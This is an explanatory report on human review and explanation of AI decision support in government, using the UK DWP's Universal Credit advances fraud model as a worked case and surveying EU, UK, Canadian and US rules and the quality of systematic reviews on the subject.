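# Human oversight and explainability of AI decision support in public administration: what systematic reviews find

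## What does it mean for a person to oversee AI advice in government?

Human oversight of AI decision support means that people in a public authority monitor an AI system and can correct or stop it. AI decision support gives an official a score, ranking, summary or recommendation, but the official formally makes the decision. Governments use such systems for benefits, child protection, fraud checks, bail, health resources and budgets. Laws and guidelines address the risks mainly through two safeguards, a review of the advice by an official and an explanation of how the system produced it. This official, called the reviewer, must check the output and can accept, change or reject it. A decision that departs from the advice is called an override. Oversight also includes the people who test the system, monitor its error rates across cases and can switch it off.

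### One claim, from form to appeal

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance on it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) granted 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the financial year 2024/25. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, a machine-learning model checks these requests for fraud before any money goes out. Previously, every claimant had to attend an appointment first.

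The claimant fills in the claim, and the Universal Credit system passes the data to the model in real time. Claimants cannot see which details raise suspicion, because the department withholds most of the technical description under an exemption for preventing crime.

The model then computes a probability that the request is fraudulent. It is a classifier trained on past requests with known outcomes, and it sorts new requests into high risk and the rest. If officials misjudged some of those past requests, the model has learned their mistakes too.

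Requests that the model scores above a threshold go to staff for review, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also delays more honest people. Whoever runs the model sets the threshold, and a caseworker reviewing a single file cannot change it. The DWP reports that the model finds fraud about three times as well as random selection, but that does not show how many flagged people are honest. If 3 in 100 requests were fraudulent, 100 flagged requests would include 9 frauds and 91 requests from honest claimants. Nobody knows the true rate exactly. Schofield (2025), the department's top official, concedes in a letter to MPs, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure it.

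The first person involved is a DWP employee, who looks at all the available information and approves or declines the request. The employee does not see the score or learn that a model sent the case, and the department mixes in cases from a control group. This design guards against automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, because reviewers cannot defer to a score they never see. It also leaves little opening for selective adherence, which means following advice only when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes. However, reviewers cannot question the score either, and anyone who approves a flagged request overrides the model without knowing it. Schofield writes that over three years staff rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. The number of rejections does not show how often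 reviewers approved flagged requests.

Claimants see the outcome of their request, and when staff approve a flagged one, the median wait is one day longer than for a request approved automatically. A claimant who is refused can make another request, and the refusal does not automatically end the underlying Universal Credit claim. Claimants can also appeal in the ordinary way, though there is no separate route for cases the model flagged. But *You reap what you code* (2023), by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, examined Universal Credit decisions in general and found inadequate reasons and inaccurate information about appeal rights.

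### Degrees of automation

*Conceptualizing Automated Decision-Making in Organizational Contexts* (Boos, 2024) sorts arrangements like this into four types by how a computed finding leads to an action.

In *preparing*, the algorithm supplies facts or a score, and a person still has to work out what to do. The DWP has such a tool for the messages that claimants send to their case managers. According to its *Urgent Journal Messages*, a model predicts from the wording whether a message may indicate a risk of harm, and staff use the prediction to answer urgent messages sooner.

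*Suggesting* goes further because the output implies a particular action, but a person must approve that action before it happens. This is called human-in-the-loop. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026), a review that applies Boos's scheme to public offices, places a Dutch system for detecting illegal rentals in this category. The system produces risk scores, and officials decide whether to investigate.

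Under *offloading*, the action goes ahead unless somebody steps in, so the person watches for unusual cases instead of approving each one. Putri and Syahrina put the public employment services of Poland and Sweden in this group. These services use statistical profiling to sort unemployed people into categories, and staff rarely override the result or have little freedom to do so. Under *superseding*, nobody can intervene before the decision takes effect, as when a speed camera's reading leads directly to a fine.

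Boos classifies AI advice by how officials use it in practice, rather than by how the system was designed. When an official accepts every suggestion without question, suggesting becomes hardly different from superseding. Polish caseworkers had the formal power to override the system but did so in fewer than 4% of cases, which Putri and Syahrina read as a sign that the power was mainly a formality. They may be right, but the percentage alone is not enough to show this, because staff would also rarely override a system that was rarely wrong.

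The advances model does not fit any single type because it plays a part in more than one decision. Its selection of whom to check is close to offloading. Boos treats insurers' fraud flags the same way, as instructions that start a review and hold up payment while it lasts. An employee who receives no suggestion decides whether to pay or refuse a flagged request. Some requests go through automatically, so the DWP's assurance that there is "always a human intervention and decision" covers only the requests that the model flags.

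Official statements about AI often depend on such distinctions. In October 2026 a minister told MPs in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The advances model refers requests to staff, so the answer seems true only if a check before payment does not count as an investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model to help choose which existing claims to review, again with staff making the decisions.

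### Fixed rules, predictions and language models

Systems with the same degree of automation can give a reviewer different kinds of advice to judge. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that a system that makes suggestions might produce a single risk score or paragraphs of text, and that these raise different problems.

Fixed-rule systems apply instructions that programmers wrote by hand. Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, which handle eligibility for public benefits, are of this kind. An official can in principle trace a result back to a rule, though thousands of intersecting rules can defeat any reader. Fixed rules can discriminate as well. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine one that refuses benefits to anybody with more than six months of continuous unemployment, and so may catch women who took maternity leave. That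 would be algorithmic bias: systematic differences in a system's errors or outputs that disadvantage a group. (Researchers measure fairness in several ways, which do not always agree.)

Predictive models derive their rule from past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania uses, scores the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. It uses logistic regression, a formula that gives each recorded fact about a family a weight that experts can read. Rystrøm and colleagues call such a model a glass box. In a black box, such as a deep neural network, even experts cannot meaningfully inspect what the model has learned. They have to test its behaviour from outside or rely on approximate explanations.

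Language models are trained on large bodies of text and can perform many tasks, including summarising files and drafting decisions. Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, lists summarisation among the uses of AI in American public administration. An official can check a score against the file but, when given a summary, tends to read it instead of the file, and only someone who reads the original will notice what is missing. A language model can also generate fluent reasons for its output, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that these may not reflect how it produced that output. Agentic systems carry out whole sequences of steps, as Estonia plans for its public-service assistant Bürokratt. Because there is no single output to approve, the overseer has to watch the process.

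Researchers often blur these differences. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 much-cited papers on AI in public administration and found that 31% cited one kind of system to motivate the work but studied another. In 41%, the conclusions were more general than the system studied could support.

### Who needs to know what

Transparency means providing information about a system's existence, purpose, data and performance. An explanation gives the reason for a particular system output or for an authority's decision, and the two reasons can differ. A model might flag a request because it resembles past frauds, while the employee refuses it because a document is inconsistent. A system is explainable if people can work out why it gave a particular output. Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed.

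A reviewer needs an explanation of the system's advice on each case, early enough to act on it, and some idea of where the system tends to fail. The reviewer can't tell from last year's performance statistics whether the advice on the current case is wrong.

The person affected needs to know the authority's reasons and have an effective way to get a different result. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a British charity, argues in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) that people should also know when an automated tool played a part in their case, because otherwise they cannot use their rights. The DWP's blind referrals make this difficult, because an employee who does not know that a model picked out the request cannot tell the claimant.

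Auditors have less use for an explanation of a single case. They need detailed information about data, error rates and differences between groups, and they may get it where the public does not. Trendall counted 17 fields in the public record of the advances model from which the DWP had withheld detail. The department disclosed more to the Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the United Kingdom. IMA (2026) reports that the department shared classified information, partly during a site visit, and that this assured the authority that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The authority could not publish the details, so outsiders have to rely on its assurance.

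To review a decision made with AI advice, a court needs the reasons for the decision, evidence of what part the system's output played in it, and the power to set it aside. How much an authority must disclose depends on the law. In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) adopts a definition of accountability that requires information, explanation and the possibility of consequences, all owed to an outside body such as a court, an ombudsman or a parliamentary committee. Transparency is therefore only part of accountability. Busuioc adds that when an algorithm informs a human decision, the account has to cover both how the output arose and what the official did with it.

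### Where discretion goes

Discretion is an official's freedom to judge how a rule applies to a case. A caseworker uses it when accepting a late form because the claimant was in hospital. Scholars of public administration have long argued that computers shift discretion to other people as well as reduce it. Officials who work through a system's categories and prompts keep some discretion, while in more automated offices it passes to the people who write the rules, choose the variables and set the thresholds.

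Putri and Syahrina find this shift most clearly in employment services. In Poland, the important choices moved to the policymakers who designed the scoring and categories, and some criteria, such as willingness to relocate, had no basis in legislation. A reviewer can override the result for one jobseeker but cannot fix a criterion that affects all of them. The shift did not happen everywhere. Portuguese employment staff kept a good deal of discretion over a poorly integrated system that ran on data from 2009–2010, and Dutch security officials treated algorithmic advice as non-binding support.

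### How to read the evidence

Much of the literature recommends human review or explanation, but even a widely repeated recommendation is not evidence that these measures work. Experiments test what people do with advice in a controlled task. Observing working offices also takes in caseloads, managers and colleagues, but makes causes harder to isolate.

A systematic review searches the literature by a stated method, then selects and synthesises studies by stated criteria. Putri and Syahrina searched one database and found 272 records. They limited these to open-access social science papers in English, which left 93. After removing four that were too old, they screened the titles and abstracts of 89, read 63 in full and kept 24. They then dropped three that covered more than one policy sector. The remaining 21 include only one study of policing and one of courts, which is too little to characterise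 either field.

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies statistically, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. To put different scales on a common footing, many use Hedges' g, the difference between two group means in units of their pooled standard deviation, corrected for small samples:

g = (1 − 3 / (4N − 9)) × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the group means, s is the pooled standard deviation (roughly, the typical spread of scores within the groups) and N is the total number of participants. If reviewers with explanations catch 14 errors on average, reviewers without them catch 12, and s is 4, then g is about 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average reviewer with explanations does better than about 69% of those without. By a rough convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but a small effect on a decision about taking a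 child into care may matter more than a large effect on a quiz.

A 95% confidence interval shows how precise such an estimate is. The procedure that produces it would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. In this example, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 with 50 reviewers in each group, and from about −0.1 to 1.1 with 20 in each. The second interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no effect, but they are equally compatible with a large one. Such a result therefore does not prove that explanations fail.

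Very large samples create the opposite problem, making even trivial differences statistically significant. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the advances tool, deals with this by assessing the size of differences separately. It compares groups by ratios, where 1 means no difference, and calls a gap "notable" only if the ratio falls outside the range from 0.80 to 1.25. However, the department overstates what significance shows when it writes that a significant result represents "a real difference". Strictly, significance means that chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large.

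## What do laws require of reviewers and explanations?

European Union law regulates AI decision support mainly through the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act sets duties for the bodies that build and use AI systems, and most of the duties relevant to reviewers apply only to high-risk systems. The GDPR gives people rights over decisions that a computer makes about them without real human involvement. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have their own rules. Most of these texts specify what reviewers must know and be free to do, but few require evidence that reviewers improve decisions.

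Duties under the AI Act depend on whether a body is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A benefits agency that buys a fraud model is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both a provider and a deployer. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes both definitions in Article 3.

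### Which public uses count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. The main entry for benefits offices covers systems that evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or that grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Other entries cover systems used in admitting people to schools and universities, hiring and managing staff, triaging emergency calls, and examining asylum and visa applications. The list also includes police tools that assess a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim, and systems that help judges research facts and law.

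A system stays on the high-risk list even if a human makes the decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a system that flags benefit applications for a case handler to investigate for possible fraud, which is high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The DWP's advances model works in much the same way, although the Act does not bind a British department handling domestic claims. The draft also treats a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim, but not if it only looks up facts such as the claimant's age. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

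Providers can exempt a listed system if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for unusual patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for an assessment. They judge this themselves and must register the system. The exemption is never available for profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, so most risk scores about individuals don't qualify.

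The list in Annex III is exhaustive, and it omits some public uses. The draft guidelines exclude tax remission because it is not a benefit or service as such. Annex III does not name child protection. A tool like Allegheny's does not clearly assess eligibility for a service, so it may fall outside the high-risk rules when a welfare agency uses it. A budget office's spending forecasts would normally fall outside them because they do not evaluate individuals.

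### What providers and deployers owe the reviewer

Article 14 is the Act's main provision on human oversight. Under the consolidated text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot when it malfunctions;
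- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

All of this applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article has a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

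The AI Act's wording on automation bias is weak. It requires providers to enable reviewers to be aware of the bias, but a reviewer can be aware of it and still follow bad advice. A warning on the screen might satisfy the letter of the law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also criticises the uneven split of responsibility between providers and deployers. The split matters because the provider designs the screen, but the deployer sets the caseload and deadlines, which may affect how carefully reviewers read it.

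Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and the oversight measures. They must also describe any technical features that help to explain an output, but only "where applicable". The Act therefore allows a provider to supply authorities with a black-box model and instructions on how to read its scores.

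Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. The article sets no minimum time per case, though an overloaded reviewer could argue that "support" includes enough time.

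These duties would be hard to meet with a design like the DWP's blind referrals, because caseworkers cannot interpret or knowingly override an output they never see. An EU authority that copied the design would probably have to assign the oversight that Article 14 requires to someone else, such as a team that monitors scores and error rates across cases. It would also have to tell applicants about the system, even if the caseworker did not know what part it played in a particular case.

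Article 4, which is separate from the high-risk rules, used to require providers and deployers to aim for a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires them only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. It also allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct algorithmic bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do this.

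### Impact assessments and the right to an explanation

Article 27 requires a public body to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. The assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, which groups it may affect and how it may harm them. It also sets out the arrangements for human oversight and what the body will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The body then notifies the national supervisory authority of the results. The body can complete all of this before any reviewer has handled a case, so the section on oversight describes planned arrangements rather than how they worked in practice.

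The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation if a deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A refused claimant could learn, for example, that a model had flagged the claim and that the official refused it because a document was missing. The article does not expressly require the deployer to explain how the model calculated its score.

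### When the duties start

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, days before those duties were due to apply.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy (Article 4) and most bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2026 | General application date, which on its wording includes Article 86 |
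| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III systems, including Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27 |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use |

Existing systems are those that entered service before 2 December 2027. The Act's high-risk rules apply to them before 2030 only if their design changes significantly after 2 December 2027. A fraud model that an agency switches on in late November 2027 could therefore run for about 32 months before the duties apply. Recital 39 of the amending regulation extends this grace period to later copies of the same unchanged model. The original Act also set the 2030 deadline, but its cut-off for existing systems was August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum think tank's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives a later date, 31 December 2030, for AI components of certain large EU-wide IT systems.

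The postponement does not delay Article 86, because it covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On its wording, people have therefore had the right to an explanation since 2 August 2026. It is doubtful how much they can do with it yet, because the right covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk, does not apply to them until December 2027.

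The grace period creates a second difficulty for people seeking an explanation under Article 86. Article 111(2) suspends the regulation, apart from its bans, for operators of high-risk systems that entered service before December 2027, which includes every such system in use today. Claimants could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, and that legislators postponed the neighbouring duties but not this one. The recital on the new dates does not mention Article 86, so courts may have to decide whether the grace period covers it.

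### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. Public authorities mostly rely on the last exception, and the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards. Under the other two, people can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A separate directive governs the use of personal data by police and criminal courts.

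In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for an authority to argue that Article 22 never applies to decision support because an official always signs the decision. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA maintained that it only calculated the score and that the bank decided. But according to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal.

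The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, the borrower would be unable to get an explanation. The bank would not know how the score was calculated, and the agency would know but would not have to tell her, because it had not made the decision.

*SCHUFA* concerned two private companies and a loan, so its consequences for public offices are not fully settled. Its reasoning would fit a welfare office that buys risk scores from a contractor and refuses nearly everyone with a bad score. If the office calculates the scores itself, the more direct question is whether its officials contribute anything to the decision. Either way, what officials do with the score matters more than their formal powers. Override rates like the Polish employment service's could therefore become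 evidence in court, although a low rate proves little by itself.

If a decision does fall under Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained what this means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

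The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person affected how far different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency could tell a benefit claimant that the model would not have flagged the claim if the bank account had been open for a year. A formula, a description of every computing step, or a general leaflet about machine learning would not be enough.

Companies cannot refuse access to information just by claiming that it is a trade secret. They must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right of access. Public authorities more often worry that disclosure would help fraudsters. Article 23 of the GDPR allows legislation to restrict the right of access for public interests such as social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

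The right to this information is certain only where Article 22 of the GDPR applies. Article 86 of the AI Act is wider in that it also covers decisions an official makes on the basis of a system's output. But it is limited to high-risk systems and does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that these limits may keep Article 86 secondary to the GDPR. The GDPR itself may also change. Kowalski reported in August 2026 that a draft regulation to amend it was still before the European Parliament.

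### Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more human involvement when a system's decisions have a greater potential impact. It binds federal departments and covers systems that make or support administrative decisions. Departments answer a published questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, to place each system at one of four levels. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the two upper levels. Departments must also test their data for bias before launch, monitor outcomes and give people a meaningful explanation, which must be more detailed at the higher levels. A department could meet the requirement for a human decision by having an official approve every decision at the upper levels, without measuring what the official's review adds.

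In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with more permissive rules. Organisations may make most significant decisions solely by automated means if they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so they can influence which decisions need the safeguards.

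American federal agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies to high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that does not comply, unless they obtain a waiver. The memorandum does not bind states or counties, so it does not govern Allegheny County's child-protection scores.

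Other countries have less detailed rules. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already require some human involvement in AI-driven decisions.

### What makes human intervention meaningful

In joint guidelines in 2018, European data protection authorities wrote that oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and that the person responsible needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

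The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted in 2025 on more detailed guidance. The guidance covers the reviewer, the technology, the work process and the organisation's governance. Reviewers need enough knowledge and time, and must be able to weigh circumstances that the algorithm leaves out. Time pressure or an unclear screen can make their role symbolic. The guidance is closer to daily office work than Article 14 because it covers conditions that an employer controls. But an office can meet its description of good intervention without knowing whether decisions have improved.

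The binding texts leave the same gap. The AI Act's accuracy requirements concern the system, and the Canadian tests concern data and outcomes. The American memorandum comes closest to filling the gap, because it requires pre-deployment testing to reflect expected real-world outcomes, which depend partly on what staff do with the advice. But it does not expressly require agencies to compare results with and without a reviewer. Article 14 of the AI Act requires "effective" oversight, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address such a requirement. Ben Green surveyed 41 oversight policies and criticised them for relying on abilities that reviewers often lack.

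Reviewers can add errors even when they are trained and have full authority to override a system. Suppose a system gives wrong advice in 100 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers override it 60 times. If 25 of those overrides correct a mistake and 35 replace good advice with a wrong decision, the office ends up with 110 errors instead of 100. Its records would show that qualified staff regularly override the system. To discover the problem, someone would have to establish the right answers in a sample of cases and check both the reviewers' decisions and the system's advice against them.

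## What have the systematic reviews studied, and how sound are they?

The broad systematic reviews of AI in government cover uses ranging from chatbots to fraud detection. They mainly collect the benefits and risks that researchers discuss. Very few of the studies they include measure the effect of having a human reviewer or an explanation.

The usual starting point is *Implications of the use of artificial intelligence in public governance* (Zuiderwijk, Chen and Salem, 2021), which covers 26 studies. *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Government Functions* (2024) sorts 61 papers by government function, such as health, education and social protection. *Navigating Governmental Choices* (Caiza, Sanguña, Tusa and colleagues, 2024) and *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alrawahna, Alzghoul and Awad, 2025) both examine AI's influence on government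 decisions. *Integrating AI in Public Governance* (2025) adds a model of what an institution needs in order to adopt AI. The largest of the six is *The rise of algorithmic governance and the dual revolution* (2026), with 694 articles. Other reviews are narrower, such as Putri and Syahrina's on discretion and one from the University of Twente on policing and fraud detection.

Where a review gives no search date, the table shows the publication years it covered.

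| Review | Databases and dates | Studies | Empirical share | Quality appraised? | On transparency, explainability, supervision and bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuiderwijk and colleagues | Web of Science, Scopus, Digital Government Reference Library; April and November 2020 | 26 | No share given; 16 used literature reviews | Yes; minor concerns about 10 | Officials struggle to understand and explain opaque systems; poor data can bias results; important decisions may lose the human element |
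| *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Government Functions* | Scopus, Web of Science; 2012–2023 | 61 | 72%, including mixed methods | Yes, but partly by topic and citations | Bias and opacity are challenges; people should oversee AI decisions; explanations should suit different audiences |
| Caiza and colleagues | Scopus, SpringerLink, Web of Science; 2019–2023 | 50 or 43 | No share given | Method described, no results | Opacity hinders accountability and the correction of bias; use interpretable models, oversight and appeals |
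| Alrawahna and colleagues | Scopus, Web of Science, IEEE Xplore, ACM and publishers' sites; 2020–early 2025 | 43 | No share given; 9 of the 20 it tabulates | No results | Test for bias, explain outputs, have people review significant decisions |
| *Integrating AI in Public Governance* | Scopus, Digital Government Reference Library, Google Scholar; December 2024 | 67 | 13% "empirical assessments" | Yes; pass mark above 3.5 out of 7 | Bias and loss of human oversight are the most cited risks; combine AI with human review |
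| *The rise of algorithmic governance and the dual revolution* | Web of Science | 694 | Not in its abstract | Not in its abstract | Bias and broken accountability are the main problems; keep "meaningful human control" |

The shares of empirical studies are not comparable. The 72% includes surveys of whether civil servants are willing to use AI, which cannot show whether they catch its mistakes. The 13% leaves out the 41% of studies that the review classifies as hybrid, some of which also contain data.

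### Where the reviews agree

All six reviews associate AI with greater efficiency, but two of them largely assume this in their research questions. Caiza and colleagues ask how AI enhances efficiency and effectiveness, and *Integrating AI in Public Governance* asks how it improves efficiency. The second review gives some figures, such as a cut of nearly 40% in processing time when Estonia automated permit requests and document checks. But faster processing does not show that the decisions were right.

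The reviews also describe largely the same risks: opaque systems, biased results and unclear accountability, which can make each other worse. Zuiderwijk and colleagues report that officials who cannot understand a system have trouble explaining it to citizens, and that officials may become mediators between the system and the public instead of decision-makers. Alrawahna and colleagues point out that when something goes wrong, it may be unclear whether the developer, the vendor, the agency or the frontline official should be held responsible.

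The usual remedies are human oversight and explainable output. Alrawahna and colleagues suggest having a caseworker review the algorithm's recommendation before the decision becomes final, and they call transparency and explainability "non-negotiable requirements". *Integrating AI in Public Governance* goes further and asserts that models combining AI with human review "ensure legitimacy and adaptiveness", but it offers no measurement of either. Zuiderwijk and colleagues are more cautious. They list the loss of the human element as an ethical challenge, and they call for more empirical work and for measurement of how AI performs in government.

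### Recommended often, tested rarely

A safeguard has been tested only if someone has compared what happens with and without it, no matter how many authors recommend it. To test explanations, for example, a benefits agency could give two groups of caseworkers the same past claims, whose correct outcomes are known. Both groups would see the system's advice, but only one would also see explanations of it, and the agency would then compare how many errors each group made.

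Very few of the studies in these reviews aimed to measure an effect of oversight or explanation. None of the 26 studies that Zuiderwijk and colleagues included did. Judging by their titles, only two of the 61 papers in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Government Functions* did. The 50 references in Caiza and colleagues seem to include none, although one studied how a government's description of an AI system affects citizens' trust in the system's recommendations. Alrawahna and colleagues cite four relevant experiments among their 50 references, and one of these experiments is also in the 2024 review of government functions.

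That makes five different experiments across four reviews, and most of them measured something other than the quality of decisions:

- Aoki (2021) studied whether the public trusts AI more when assured that humans are still in the decision loop.
- Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) studied whether explanations make automated decisions seem more trustworthy to citizens.
- Selten and colleagues (2023) studied whether Dutch police officers trust AI recommendations, with and without explanations.
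- Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) studied whether officials follow advice from an algorithm more readily than advice from a human expert.
- Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied whether explanations help people make correct decisions in a simulation.

Going by Alrawahna and colleagues' description, only the last of these counted correct decisions. Trust is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy, because people can trust a bad system. For example, telling the public that humans are involved might reassure them even if those humans never caught an error.

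Reviews can also report the results of such experiments inconsistently. Alrawahna and colleagues correctly record in a table that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general automation bias among officials. Elsewhere they cite the same article for cases in which officials relied too heavily on AI and missed its errors, with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as the example. The article does discuss that scandal, but a single case cannot show how often officials defer to a system.

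*Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Government Functions* cites the same experiment as one of its sources for the claim that AI contributes to transparency and accountability, but never reports what the experiment found. It also cites Aoki's experiment on public trust for the "necessity of human oversight", together with a paper numbered P65, although its list of papers ends at P61.

Other kinds of review examine effects more directly. Meta-analyses pool measured results from experiments on people working with AI, and a realist synthesis from Delft examines the conditions under which oversight works. The broad reviews are more useful for showing what concerns researchers. If many of them list opacity as a problem, an agency has a reason to look into it, but it still does not know whether showing caseworkers an explanation would help.

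### The same studies, counted again

The six reviews together list more than 900 studies, but that total counts some of them more than once. Kuziemski and Misuraca's 2020 article on automated decisions in democracies appears in four of the reviews. Twenty of the 50 references in Alrawahna and colleagues are also among the 50 in Caiza and colleagues. Seven of the 26 studies in Zuiderwijk and colleagues also appear in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Government Functions*.

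Reviews of the same subject normally share some studies, but overlap is a bigger problem when reviews count other reviews as studies. Alrawahna and colleagues include the Caiza and Zuiderwijk reviews among their 43 studies. In the 2024 review of government functions, 12 of the 61 "primary" papers are earlier reviews. These include Zuiderwijk's review and a 2019 review by Gomes de Sousa and colleagues, which Zuiderwijk's had already included. A single study can therefore support a conclusion two or three times and look like new evidence each time.

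Claims can also become firmer as they pass from one review to the next. Zuiderwijk and colleagues list efficiency, better decisions and lower costs as *potential* benefits, but *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Government Functions* cites them, along with two other papers, for the statement that AI "brings increased efficiency, better decision-making, improved service quality, and reduced costs". Alrawahna and colleagues misreport the number of sources in Zuiderwijk's review as 58, when it was 26.

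Agreement among these reviews is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among six research teams that had each studied different offices. Several of the reviews cover some of the same articles, and in places they draw on each other.

### What the searches leave out

Zuiderwijk and colleagues may have missed tests of oversight because of how they searched. Many experiments on how people use AI advice appear in computer science journals and conference proceedings, but the review excluded computer science in two of its three databases because Zuiderwijk and colleagues expected the papers to be too technical. They searched only titles in those two databases, and of the 68 results from Scopus they considered only the 30 that the database ranked as most relevant. They searched in 2020, and all five of the experiments above were published later.

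*Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Government Functions* accepted only articles from journals ranked by the Chartered Association of Business Schools, a British body. This filter removed 2,404 of 2,870 records (84%) before anyone judged their relevance. It also excluded all conference papers. These reviews therefore contain few tests partly because of their filters, so the small number doesn't show that hardly any tests exist.

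Reliance on one database is another limitation. *The rise of algorithmic governance and the dual revolution* used only Web of Science. *Integrating AI in Public Governance* searched three sources, but all 67 studies it kept came from Scopus. Fanfani, Ipsaro Palesi and Nesi (2026) also searched only Web of Science for *Human-Centered AI for Decision Support Systems*, a review of 90 studies from nine fields, including healthcare and transport. They list the lack of a written protocol as a limitation. A protocol sets the criteria in advance so that reviewers cannot adjust them after seeing the results.

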